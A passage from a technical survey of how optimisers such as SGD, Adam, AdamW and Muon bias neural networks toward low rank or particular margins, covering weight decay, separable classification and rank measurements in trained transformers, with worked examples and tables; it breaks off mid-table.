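*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves this for small learning rates, over about 1/η² steps and with 1 − β₂ proportional to η². RMSProp lowers the same sum, since the result doesn't depend on β₁. This is consistent with Ravi and Sridhar's finding that low-rank recovery needs momentum before the normalisation, because momentum can matter while the modes are growing and make no difference to the slow drift afterwards. The ε in Adam's denominator matters in both phases. If ε is much larger than the noisy gradients, the measure becomes the ordinary trace again, and Adam drifts as SGD does.

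A diagonal matrix with entries wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² shows how the two measures can disagree. With one training point, whose input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and target is 4, an exact fit requires the four entries to sum to 4. If uᵢ or vᵢ is zero for every i, the nonzero diagonal entries of the Hessian are 4|wᵢ|.

| Exact fit | Rank | Trace of H (SGD) | Sum of the roots (Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 16 | 8 |
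| (5, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 24 | 6.47 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 16 | 4 |

The trace is the same for the rank-4 and rank-1 solutions and higher for the rank-2 solution. The sum of the roots falls with every drop in rank, but it has more than one minimum. Putting all of the 4 into any single entry gives a local minimum, so the solution Adam reaches depends on where it starts.

### Sparse vectors and low-rank matrices

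*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* tested both predictions. One experiment had 10,000 unknown coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, written as differences of squares as in the example. The inputs were random ±1 vectors, and the training targets had label noise. Adam's test loss fell abruptly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as examples were added. For this model, the sum of the roots is a sum of √|w|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly than SGD's sum of |w|.

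Something about the rescaling other than the exponent probably contributes, perhaps the speed at which small coefficients move. The same experiment included AdamE, a variant that divides by v^λ in place of √v and so lowers the sum of Hᵢᵢ^(1−λ). Even a small λ gave the same abrupt recovery as Adam, although at λ = 0.01 this sum is almost identical to SGD's.

The other experiment repeated Gatmiry and colleagues' matrix problem at depths 2 and 5, using Adam with its usual β values and a learning rate of 10⁻³. As predicted, Adam reduced the sum of the roots but left the trace high. Its test loss was higher than SGD's at a similar training loss.

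The paper's explanation is that Adam's measure doesn't necessarily favour low rank when the Hessian isn't diagonal. For two factors and random measurements, a short calculation suggests a slightly different explanation, that the measure depends on how W is spread across the columns of the factors. The Hessian entry for any weight in column k of U is proportional to the squared length of column k of V, and vice versa, so the sum of the square roots of these entries is proportional to the total length of all the columns. If W has a single mode of strength 4 that sits in one column of each factor, both columns have length 2 and the total is 4. If the same mode is spread evenly over four columns of each factor, each column has length 1 and the total is 8, although W is unchanged.

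Some of Adam's drift therefore goes into rearranging columns, which doesn't affect predictions. The lowest total for a given W is twice the sum of √σ over its modes, which favours low rank even more than the nuclear norm does, so Adam's difficulty seems to be in reaching that minimum. Random weights spread every mode over all 60 columns, and from there Adam may stall in one of many local minima. SGD avoids this problem because the two-factor trace doesn't depend on how the columns are arranged.

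### What weight decay penalises in a product

With two factors, weight decay also penalises ‖U‖² + ‖V‖². In that case, label noise acts on SGD like a very weak weight decay that doesn't change the fit. Actual weight decay is stronger and changes the fit.

Suppose training adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, with λ now standing for the strength of the decay. In a product of L factors, a mode of strength σ costs least when the factors share it equally, each with strength σ^(1/L). Its cost is then

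(λ/2)·L·σ^(2/L).

At depth 2 this is λσ, so the total over all modes is λ times the nuclear norm. At greater depth the exponent 2/L drops below 1, and the total depends more on how many modes are nonzero and less on their size. The table gives the penalty at λ = 1 for two matrices with the same nuclear norm.

| Depth | One mode of strength 4 | Four modes of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
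| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

At depth 1, where the matrix is not factorised, weight decay favours spreading strength over many modes, whereas Zhao's ratio penalty produces low rank. From depth 3 on, weight decay favours concentrating strength in fewer modes.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove the depth-2 case for any differentiable loss. A pair of factors is a local minimum of the loss with decay exactly when the factors are balanced and their product is a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices whose rank the factors allow. The nuclear-norm penalty also takes effect well before convergence. Gradient flow alone would keep UᵀU − VᵀV constant, but decay multiplies it by e^(−2λt), so the factors become balanced and the decay penalty approaches the nuclear-norm penalty exponentially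 fast.

If every entry of the target is known, weight decay of strength λ on a product of two factors reduces each singular value s to max(s − λ, 0). With λ = 0.4, a target with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 gives a product with nonzero singular values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its rank is 3. A single matrix trained with the same decay has all five values divided by 1.4 and keeps rank 5.

Weight decay also speeds up gradient descent's slow removal of modes that the target lacks. With λ = 0.01, the depth-2 law for such a mode becomes dσ/dt = −2σ² − 2λσ, and a mode that starts at 0.2 falls to 10⁻⁶ in about 460 units of time instead of 500,000. Even mild decay can therefore hide the difference between how gradient descent and the sign-like optimisers remove these modes.

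### SGD with decay forgets its old updates

The penalty argument needs a product of matrices, but another mechanism works on a single layer of almost any network trained with small-batch SGD. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) derive it in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*.

1. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it has rank 1. A batch of B examples gives a gradient G of rank at most B.
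2. With a penalty of λ‖W‖² (they leave out the ½), each step replaces W by (1 − 2ηλ)W − ηG.
3. After n steps, the old W has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ. What remains is a sum of n recent gradients, with rank at most nB.
4. Choosing n so that the old part is negligible shows that the normalised W lies within a distance δ of a matrix of rank at most B·ln(2/δ)/(2ηλ).

Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should therefore all lower the rank. The theorem assumes only that the size of W changes little from one step to the next late in training. It requires no assumption about the data or about convergence to a minimum.

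The bound is loose. The earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022), compares it with a real network whose layers are 10,000 units wide, trained with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At a generous tolerance of δ = 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. With the more ordinary B = 128 and λ = 0.0005, it would exceed two million. *Neural Rank Collapse* makes the same objection for large batches. The bound is even looser for layers that reuse their weights within an example. *The Secret Low Rank Bias of Regularized SGD* (2026) notes that a query matrix applies to every token, so one example's gradient can have a rank as high as the number of tokens.

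The predictions matched the experiments much better than the bound did. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small images of CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, using SGD without momentum. They measured rank as the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, and they saw the same pattern in other image networks, including a vision transformer. Adding momentum of 0.9 in a fully connected network didn't change the pattern. With λ set to zero, batch size had almost no effect on rank.

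The proof relies on low-rank updates, so it doesn't carry over to Adam, whose division by √v can raise their rank.

### Two kinds of decay under Adam

*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows that, for SGD, adding a squared-weight penalty to the loss (an L2 penalty) is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly (decoupled decay). The two differ under Adam. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient, which Adam then divides by √v̂. AdamW uses decoupled decay, so it subtracts ηλw from the weights without dividing by √v̂.

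*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for AdamW, that under Adam an L2 penalty regularises parameters with large gradients less. For two weights of size 1 with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and λ = 0.001, the penalty moves the first by 0.001η per step and the second by 0.1η.

That comparison is about speed, and it reverses for the point where training stops. With an L2 penalty, Adam stops where g + λw = 0, and dividing by √v̂ doesn't move that point. If the run converges, it reaches a stationary point of the same penalised loss that SGD would minimise, and at depth 2 the link to the nuclear norm still holds. AdamW stops where the average rescaled gradient cancels the decay. If noise of typical size c dominates the gradient, that is where g/c = −λw, or g = −λc·w, which amounts to an L2 penalty of strength λc. Parameters with noisier gradients therefore get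 a stronger penalty, and the match with the nuclear norm is only approximate.

Kobayashi and colleagues similarly show that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same stationary points as an L2-penalised loss with a different strength. *Cautious Weight Decay* finds that AdamW implicitly optimises an altered objective that depends on λ. Without noise, AdamW's decay would have very little effect, because a gradient of about 10⁻⁹ is enough to cancel it for a weight of size 1 with λ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The rank that AdamW reaches should therefore depend on the batch size as well as on λ, though none of these papers tests this directly.

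### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of two matrices, so the depth-2 penalty applies to them. Each attention head contains the query-key product W_KᵀW_Q and the product of its value weights with the output projection. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens with AdamW, varying the decay on the attention weights separately from the rest. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The rank of both products fell as the decay increased, and the same happened in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

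Weight decay on the attention weights had little effect on predictions. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, test perplexity (lower is better) was 11.63 with no attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. Raising the feed-forward decay had a larger effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the query and key weights in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model are nearly balanced, as weight decay would make them. This is weak evidence that decay balanced them, because random query and key matrices of that shape, drawn at the same scale, are already nearly balanced before training.

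A larger study casts doubt on how much rank the usual weight decay removes. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with AdamW. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the standard decay of 0.1 left both the query-key product and the value product of the attention layers near full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value product close to full rank. In their Llama-2 models, the value product kept its rank up to a decay of 1.0, but above that both its rank and the models' performance collapsed.

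Training length may explain part of the disagreement. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone takes about 33,000 steps to shrink a weight by a factor of e, so it has little effect in a short run.

### Which low ranks to credit to decay

We can safely attribute the low rank in the matrix experiments to the optimiser. Arora and colleagues, Singh, and Zhao (in the first set of completion runs) used no penalty, so weight decay can't explain the differences between optimisers there.

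In image networks trained with SGD, the link between small batches and low rank depends mainly on weight decay, since it nearly vanished when Galanti and colleagues turned decay off. Weight decay could also contribute to the batch-size effect that Jacobs and Burkholz found in DeiT-small under Muon, because training recipes for that model normally include it. Repeating their experiment with λ = 0 would separate the effect of decay from that of noise on Muon's steps.

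In attention layers, weight decay causes the drop in rank that follows an increase in λ. But the near-full rank at the standard λ suggests that Adam has no strong implicit bias towards low rank in a 1-billion-parameter language model, since such a bias should have lowered the rank there with or without help from decay.

Some loss of effective rank probably comes from the optimisation path. *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* followed the singular values of convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks and found that the large ones grew much faster than the small ones, even though neighbouring layers were only weakly aligned. Weight decay lowered the rank further. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also found that higher decay gave lower rank, until the weights collapsed altogether. Comparing optimisers at the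 same decay coefficient λ doesn't show how much the path and decay each contribute, because the same λ has a different strength under SGD and AdamW. The cleanest comparison is with decay turned off for all of them.

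## Classification: which margin each optimiser maximises

The matrix experiments described so far mostly used a squared loss, which a finite matrix can bring to zero. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, and most theorems about adaptive optimisers concern this case. According to these theorems, each optimiser keeps a different measure of the weights small. Whether low rank has any advantage in a factorised classifier depends on that measure.

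### Why only the direction settles

A linear classifier with weights w assigns an input x to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The score of an example with label y is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−score)), which falls as the score rises but stays above zero.

The data are separable if some w gives every example a positive score. Doubling that w doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite w is a minimum and the weights grow without bound during training. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, which can converge while the length grows.

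The margin of w is the lowest score in the training set divided by the size of w. If size means Euclidean length, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. If size means the largest absolute weight, a different direction of w can have the largest margin. Suppose the training set is a single example with label +1 and input (1, 2), the input from the regression problem in the background section.

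| Direction of w | Margin by Euclidean length | Margin by largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 |

Each direction has the larger margin under one measure, and the two classify some new inputs differently. For (1, −0.8), the first gives −0.6 and the second gives +0.2.

### Gradient descent and the Euclidean margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. This holds for any starting point and any step size small enough for training to converge.

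Gradient descent favours the largest Euclidean margin because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a high score contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−score), so an example with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. Late in training, the weights w therefore grow only along a combination of the nearest examples, which is the condition that characterises the largest Euclidean margin.

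The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls like 1/t, but the weights grow only like log t, and the distance to the final direction shrinks like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can still help after the training error reaches zero. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000. The validation loss more than doubled meanwhile, because larger weights increase the loss on the images the model still misclassifies.

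In a small two-dimensional test, Adam had still not reached this direction after two million epochs.

### Adagrad remembers, RMSProp and Adam forget

On separable data the gradients shrink fast enough for Adagrad's sum of squared gradients to converge. Each weight's scale then freezes at a value that depends on the whole run. Qian and Qian (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data*, prove that Adagrad with a small constant learning rate ends at the direction that minimises

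√S₁·w₁² + √S₂·w₂² + …

among all w that give every example a score of at least 1. Sᵢ is the final sum for weight i, including ε. This is a Euclidean margin in stretched coordinates, and the stretching depends on the starting point and the learning rate.

For the input (1, 2) with ε = 0, the roots are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the minimum has w₁ = w₂, as in the regression problem. The same happens for any single input with two positive entries, so Adagrad ends in the direction (1, 1). If the first entry is negative and the second positive, it ends in the direction (−1, 1). Two almost identical inputs on either side of the vertical axis can therefore send Adagrad in perpendicular directions. Qian and Qian also show that Adagrad and gradient descent agree on a good share of random datasets. They agree, for instance, when the set of acceptable weight vectors has a corner that stays the closest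 point to the origin however the axes are stretched.

In RMSProp and Adam, old gradients fade from the average of squared gradients, so ε eventually outweighs it and every weight's gradient is scaled by the same factor. *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Wang, Meng et al., 2020) uses this to prove that RMSProp and Adam without momentum converge in direction to a stationary point of the Euclidean maximum-margin problem, while Adagrad in general does not. The result covers homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, where multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The maximum-margin problem is no longer convex for a network, so the stationary point may not have the largest margin.

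If ε is zero and the learning rate decays, the gradient hardly changes within Adam's averaging window, so each step is close to a sign-descent step. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam then converges to the direction with the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight. For the input (1, 2), that direction is (1, 1). If the learning rate decays more slowly than 1/t, the time this takes is polynomial in the accuracy. Sign steps don't shrink with the gradient, so the weights grow much faster than under gradient descent and soon become large compared with their starting values.

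### When epsilon takes over

The two results about Adam describe different stages of one run. In the one-example problem, take ε = 10⁻⁸ and a constant learning rate of 0.001. While the gradient is much larger than ε, both weights grow by 0.001 per step. The gradient falls to 10⁻⁸ when the score reaches 18.4, after about 6,100 steps, with both weights at 6.1. Adam then steps along (1, 2), but each step raises the score, which makes the next step smaller. A rough calculation that treats the switch as sudden gives about 4×10¹⁵ further steps before w₂ is 1.5 times w₁. In the Euclidean solution, w₂ is twice w₁.

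*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves that this separation is general for full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε. If the learning rate decays like 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to the square of log(1/ε), but reaching a Euclidean margin clearly above that of the sign-like solution takes a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate decays like 1/t, the time until the steps become gradient-like grows as a power of 1/ε, and the time to reach the larger margin grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

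The paper also tested a small ReLU network that separated handwritten 3s from 6s. Training accuracy reached 100% within about ten steps. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the updates became gradient-like after about 3,000 steps, yet by step 100,000 the Euclidean margin had moved only 30% of the way from sign descent's value to gradient descent's. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it had moved half of the way. Depending on the data, this slow drift can improve or worsen test accuracy long after the training error has reached zero.

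Training can converge to other separators if ε changes during the run. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) shrinks ε at a fixed exponential rate and proves, for Adam without its moving averages, that this rate determines which separator training converges to.

### Momentum, Muon and deeper networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to smooth homogeneous networks and to optimisers with momentum. Their idea is that an optimiser only needs to approximate steepest descent in the long run. With a decaying learning rate, the gradient changes so slowly that the momentum average ends up pointing the same way. Each optimiser then inherits the margin of the method without momentum:

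| Optimiser | Size that the margin divides by |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Euclidean length of all parameters |
| Signum, and Adam with ε = 0 | Largest absolute parameter |
| Muon | Largest singular value in any weight matrix |

People often run Muon on the weight matrices and Adam on everything else. For that combination, the size is the larger of Muon's term and Adam's term, after multiplying Muon's term by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. The learning rates therefore affect which solution training reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

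Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones, with ε = 10⁻²⁰ so that its effect was negligible. Gradient descent reached the largest margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the parameters. Signum and Adam reached the largest margins relative to the maximum absolute parameter, and Muon reached the largest relative to the maximum singular value. Signum's margin was larger than Adam's on the measure they share, probably because Signum is closer to sign descent.

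In a linear classifier with many classes, the weights form a matrix W, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves corresponding results for Adam, sign descent and Muon in this setting. None of these norms favours low rank when applied directly to W. As in regression, a preference for low rank requires factorising W.

### One example at a time

Full-batch Adam behaves like a sign-based method because its numerator and denominator use the same summed gradient. With one example per step, the denominator averages the squares of separate gradients, and the root of a sum of squares generally differs from the size of the sum. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that this can change the direction the classifier converges to, even with ε = 0.

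One of the paper's datasets contains (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with the same label. Within each example, every entry has the same absolute value, so when Adam processes one example at a time, its denominator is the same for every weight. It then behaves like scalar-Adam and converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, while full-batch Adam converges to the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin, which is measured relative to the largest absolute weight.

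The limit of single-example Adam depends on the data. In a second dataset, each example has one large entry, of size 1, 2, 4 or 8, and 0.1 elsewhere. The example with the 1 is by far the hardest to classify, so nearly all of the gradient soon comes from it. Its entries cancel as in the single-example problem, and single-example Adam reaches the same direction as full-batch Adam. On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam ended at a third direction, closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam's direction was.

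For general data, Baek and colleagues describe the limit only for β₂ close to 1, and they assume that the direction converges. They also prove that Signum maximises the same margin at any batch size as it does with the full batch, if its momentum is close enough to 1. SGD maximises the Euclidean margin at any batch size.

### From margins to rank

Suppose each input is a matrix X and the classifier scores it as ⟨X, W⟩ with W = UVᵀ. The score is smooth in the factors, and doubling both factors quadruples it, so the model is homogeneous and the theorems of Gronich and Vardi apply. Maximising the margin means finding the smallest factors that give every example a score of at least 1.

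For gradient descent, the smallest solution has the lowest ‖U‖² + ‖V‖². As with weight decay, minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm of W, which favours low rank.

For Muon, the size is the largest singular value of either factor. The largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values, and balanced factors reach that bound. Muon is therefore biased toward the W with the smallest largest singular value. Raising the other singular values to that level doesn't change the largest one, so minimising it doesn't favour keeping the others at zero.

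Adam without ε is biased toward factors whose largest absolute entry is as small as possible for a given margin. Other entries can grow to that size without increasing the maximum, so this bias does not favour leaving a column of the factors at zero.

A case with one example, labelled +1, and 2×2 factors shows the consequences. X is first diag(4, 2) and then the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which has the same singular values in rotated directions. The table gives the singular values of the W with the largest margin, scaled so that the score is 1.

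| Optimiser | X = diag(4, 2) | X with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Muon | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.17 |
| Adam, ε = 0 | 0.17 and 0.17, or 0.33 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 |

Gradient descent uses only the strongest mode, while Muon always uses both modes equally. For the diagonal input, the rank-2 solution W = I/6 ties under Adam's measure with rank-1 matrices whose four entries all have size 1/6.

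The starting weights break the tie. Under sign descent on the diagonal input, each entry of U moves towards the sign of the matching entry of V, and vice versa, so matching entries end up with the same sign and grow at the same speed. Each column of the factors settles into the pattern (+, +) or (+, −), up to an overall sign, with equal probability from random weights. W has rank 1 if the two columns have the same pattern and rank 2 if they differ. With 100 columns instead of 2, the columns' contributions to the off-diagonal entries of W nearly cancel, and its singular values typically end in a ratio of about 110 to 90. Wide factors therefore push Adam's solution close to full rank, though they don't weaken gradient descent's bias toward low rank.

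For the rotated input, the best solution under Adam's measure has rank 1 and is the same as gradient descent's. But the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, and a column with the pattern (+, −) is also stationary, although it scores half as much. From a random start, Adam can therefore reach a rank-2 solution on this input too.

Baek and colleagues studied unfactorised classifiers, so it is unknown whether single-example batches would bring back some preference for low rank in Adam.

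### How long the limits take

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent maximises the nuclear-norm margin for symmetric factorised classifiers with an exponential loss, assuming that the directions of the updates and gradients converge. Unlike the squared-loss conjecture, this result doesn't need a tiny initialisation, because the weights keep growing and any finite starting point stops mattering in the limit.

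Training approaches that limit very slowly, so in a run of realistic length, low rank still depends mostly on a small initialisation. For X = diag(4, 2), the growth equations give the weaker mode a strength of √(sσ) when both modes start at s and the stronger has reached σ. With s = 1 and σ = 4, the loss is already about 2×10⁻⁹, but the weaker mode has strength 2, half that of the stronger. Reducing it to a tenth requires σ = 100 and a loss of about 10⁻¹⁸². With s = 10⁻⁴, the weaker mode is only 0.02 when σ = 4.

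The theorems for momentum, Muon and Adam also require a learning rate that shrinks towards zero while its sum over time grows without bound. For a model with two factors, Gronich and Vardi require the rate to shrink faster than 1/√t. They assume that the direction converges, and their experiments support this assumption.

Separability is the hardest condition to carry over to language models. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so a model that sees each text about once can't drive the loss to zero, and its weights need not diverge. Weight decay also stops them from diverging. Gronich and Vardi cite an earlier result that AdamW's limit points are stationary points of the loss under a cap on the largest weight. Without ε, a noise-free Adam step moves a weight by about η, while decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|, so the weight cannot stay above 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, far larger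 than typical weights in a trained network.

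## Rank in trained transformers and image models

Most of the assumptions behind the matrix results do not hold for transformers and image classifiers. Their weights start at ordinary sizes, their layers are nonlinear, and a language model never fits its training text exactly. The optimiser still affects the rank of the trained network. In transformers, Muon usually produces a higher rank than AdamW, the reverse of Singh's sensing test, where Adam's solution had nearly five times the effective rank of Muon's.

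### Which matrix, and which measure

The matrix experiments dealt mainly with the rank of the product W. Researchers who study networks report the rank of several different matrices:

- **Weights:** one layer's matrix after training.
- **Weight changes:** the trained matrix minus the initial one.
- **Gradients:** the slope of the loss for one matrix at one step.
- **Updates:** what the optimiser adds to a matrix in one step.
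- **Activations:** a matrix with one row per token or image, holding a layer's output for it.

Changing the optimiser can affect the rank of the updates far more than the rank of the gradients. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026), switching from AdamW to Muon in four-layer networks with ordinary backpropagation raised the effective rank of the gradients by only 5% to 16%, and most of these differences were not significant. *Musec* (2026) reports that Muon's updates have nearly full effective rank in all parts of a language model, as expected from an optimiser that makes their singular values equal.

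High-rank updates don't guarantee high-rank weights. To first order, an update Z changes the singular value σᵢ of the weight matrix W by uᵢᵀZvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors, and the rest of Z only rotates those vectors. In a 768×768 matrix, only 768 of the update's 589,824 components (0.13%) change the singular values. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) tracked how these components were distributed across the singular values in a 12-layer language model. Under AdamW they peaked at the largest singular values, and under Muon they were close to uniform. AdamW thus keeps reinforcing singular values that are already large, which lowers the effective rank.

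The starting point also differs from the matrix experiments, where the factors began near zero. A 768×768 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has an effective rank of about 618 and a stable rank of about 192. If training adds one mode ten times as strong as the strongest random one, the stable rank falls to about 3, but the effective rank falls only to about 584. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, prefer effective rank for this reason. In a language model they had trained towards low rank, truncating the weight matrices to their effective rank preserved the model's quality, but truncating them further sharply reduced it.

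Other authors use other formulas. For the background section's example matrix, with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the results range from 3.36 down to 1.38:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of each σ's share of the total | 3.36 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 2.91 |
| Effective rank of the squares | as effective rank, with σ² in place of σ | 2.28 |
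| Hard rank | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 1.77 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / (largest σ)² | 1.38 |

It therefore makes little sense to compare the absolute numbers of different papers. Differences between optimisers within one paper are more informative.

### Muon's weight matrices keep more of their rank

Qu and colleagues used the open NanoChat recipe to pretrain two language models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned Adam so that the two models scored about the same on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks. The query, key and value weights had a notably higher stable rank under Muon.

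Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, found a similar gap in a 124-million-parameter model trained for 5,000 steps. In the attention input projection, the participation ratio was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW, out of a possible 768, and the nuclear norms were 655.7 and 386.0. The participation ratio is the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm, so these figures imply Frobenius norms of about 86 and 82. Muon's nuclear norm is therefore higher because it spreads a similar Frobenius norm over more modes.

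Beneventano and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where AdamW kept its rank and beat Muon. On text, AdamW had lost rank and reached a higher validation loss than Muon. Muon kept its rank in both cases. Because the language and vision runs differ in many ways, the researchers treat the reversal as a sign that Muon's advantage depends on the task, and don't attribute it to images as such.

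This evidence needs more caution than usual. According to the paper, it was produced by prompting an AI system, pAI/MSc, and humans wrote only the section explaining how. They reviewed the output over five rounds, but one figure is still a placeholder, even though the text reports results from it. The rank measurements in the language model also come from a single seed. The direction of the gap in language models is more certain than its size, because other groups found it independently.

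Andriianov and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models with several optimisers and the same weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Muon and SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated basis taken from Shampoo, produced the highest effective ranks. The other optimisers had lower ranks, within a narrow range. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in three architectures trained to recognise 3D shapes, Muon produced weights with higher stable and effective ranks than Adam did in most layers.

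### Feed-forward activations and width

A transformer's feed-forward block expands each token's representation into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinearity and compresses the result. Widening the hidden layer adds capacity, but the activations may not spread into the new dimensions. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) asked how much of the added width different optimisers use.

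They trained GPT-style models with a base size of 160 million parameters on 3.15 billion tokens, varying the hidden width from 768 to 6,144. For each model they computed the hard rank of the activations after the nonlinearity and fitted

hard rank ∝ widthᵝ.

An exponent of 1 means that doubling the width doubles the rank, and an exponent of 0 means that the rank doesn't change with width. Common, mid-frequency and rare tokens each have a separate exponent. Rare tokens make up a third of the text but 97.5% of the vocabulary.

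The comparison includes Dion, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates as Muon does but limits their rank to a chosen fraction of the maximum. The table gives the results for rare tokens and the perplexity (lower is better) at a width of 3,072.

| Optimiser | Exponent | Rank after doubling the width | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.44 | ×1.36 | 34.3 |
| Dion, 1/16 of full rank | 0.40 | ×1.32 | 30.7 |
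| Dion, 1/8 | 0.48 | ×1.39 | 29.5 |
| Dion, 1/4 | 0.67 | ×1.59 | 28.8 |
| Dion, 1/2 | 0.88 | ×1.84 | 28.3 |
| Muon | 1.02 | ×2.03 | 27.9 |

The Dion rows are the most informative because they vary only the rank of the updates, in steps. The higher that rank, the faster the rank of the activations grows with width. Orthogonalising alone is not enough to beat AdamW by this measure, since Dion at 1/16 is no better.

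The AdamW exponent is uncertain by about 0.3 because its points don't lie close to a line, and each model was trained only once. But the gap remained across a learning-rate sweep, in which Muon's lowest exponent for rare tokens (0.80) was well above AdamW's highest (0.44). It also appeared in models with a base size of 350 million parameters, where the exponents were 1.13 for Muon and 0.39 for AdamW.

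The gap in rank between Muon and AdamW depends heavily on where one measures it. In the larger models at a width of 4,096, the hard rank just before the nonlinearity was 165 under Muon and 28 under AdamW, a factor of about six. Just after it, the ranks were 864 and 547, a factor of 1.6. The nonlinearity raises the rank under both optimisers, but by a much larger factor under AdamW. It can also change the order of optimisers, as Dion at half rank had a lower rank than Muon before the nonlinearity and a higher one after it.

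### Equal loss, unequal rank

AdamW's lower rank could simply reflect slower training. To test this, Jha and Reagen trained AdamW for 12,000 steps, which brought its perplexity close to that of Dion at 1/16 after 6,000 steps. Their perplexities were 34.3 and 34.2 at the smallest width, and 28.3 and 29.2 at the largest. Over all tokens, the exponent for hard rank was 0.50 for Dion and 0.03 for AdamW.

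AdamW's 0.03 reflects the absence of any pattern rather than slow growth, because width explained only 1% of the variation in its fit. In the widest AdamW model, the hard rank for rare tokens rose to 394 by step 4,000 and then fell to 246 by step 12,000, below the 365 of a model half as wide. Longer training improved the predictions while the rank fell. But this pair of runs compares AdamW with a restricted relative of Muon, and the two were trained on different amounts of text. AdamW never caught up with Muon itself, so we can't tell from this experiment whether an AdamW model as good as Muon's would still have a lower rank. The two NanoChat models are closer to such a test, since they had similar benchmark scores and different stable ranks.

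Goyal and Ramkumar separated rank from loss by changing Muon itself. Their variant sets to 1 only the singular values of the momentum above a threshold, or only those below it, and leaves the others as they are. They trained each version of their language model on 0.8 billion tokens:

| Optimiser | Final validation loss |
|---|---|
| Muon | 3.280 |
| Weak directions only, best threshold | 3.309 |
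| Weak directions only, next threshold | 3.409 |
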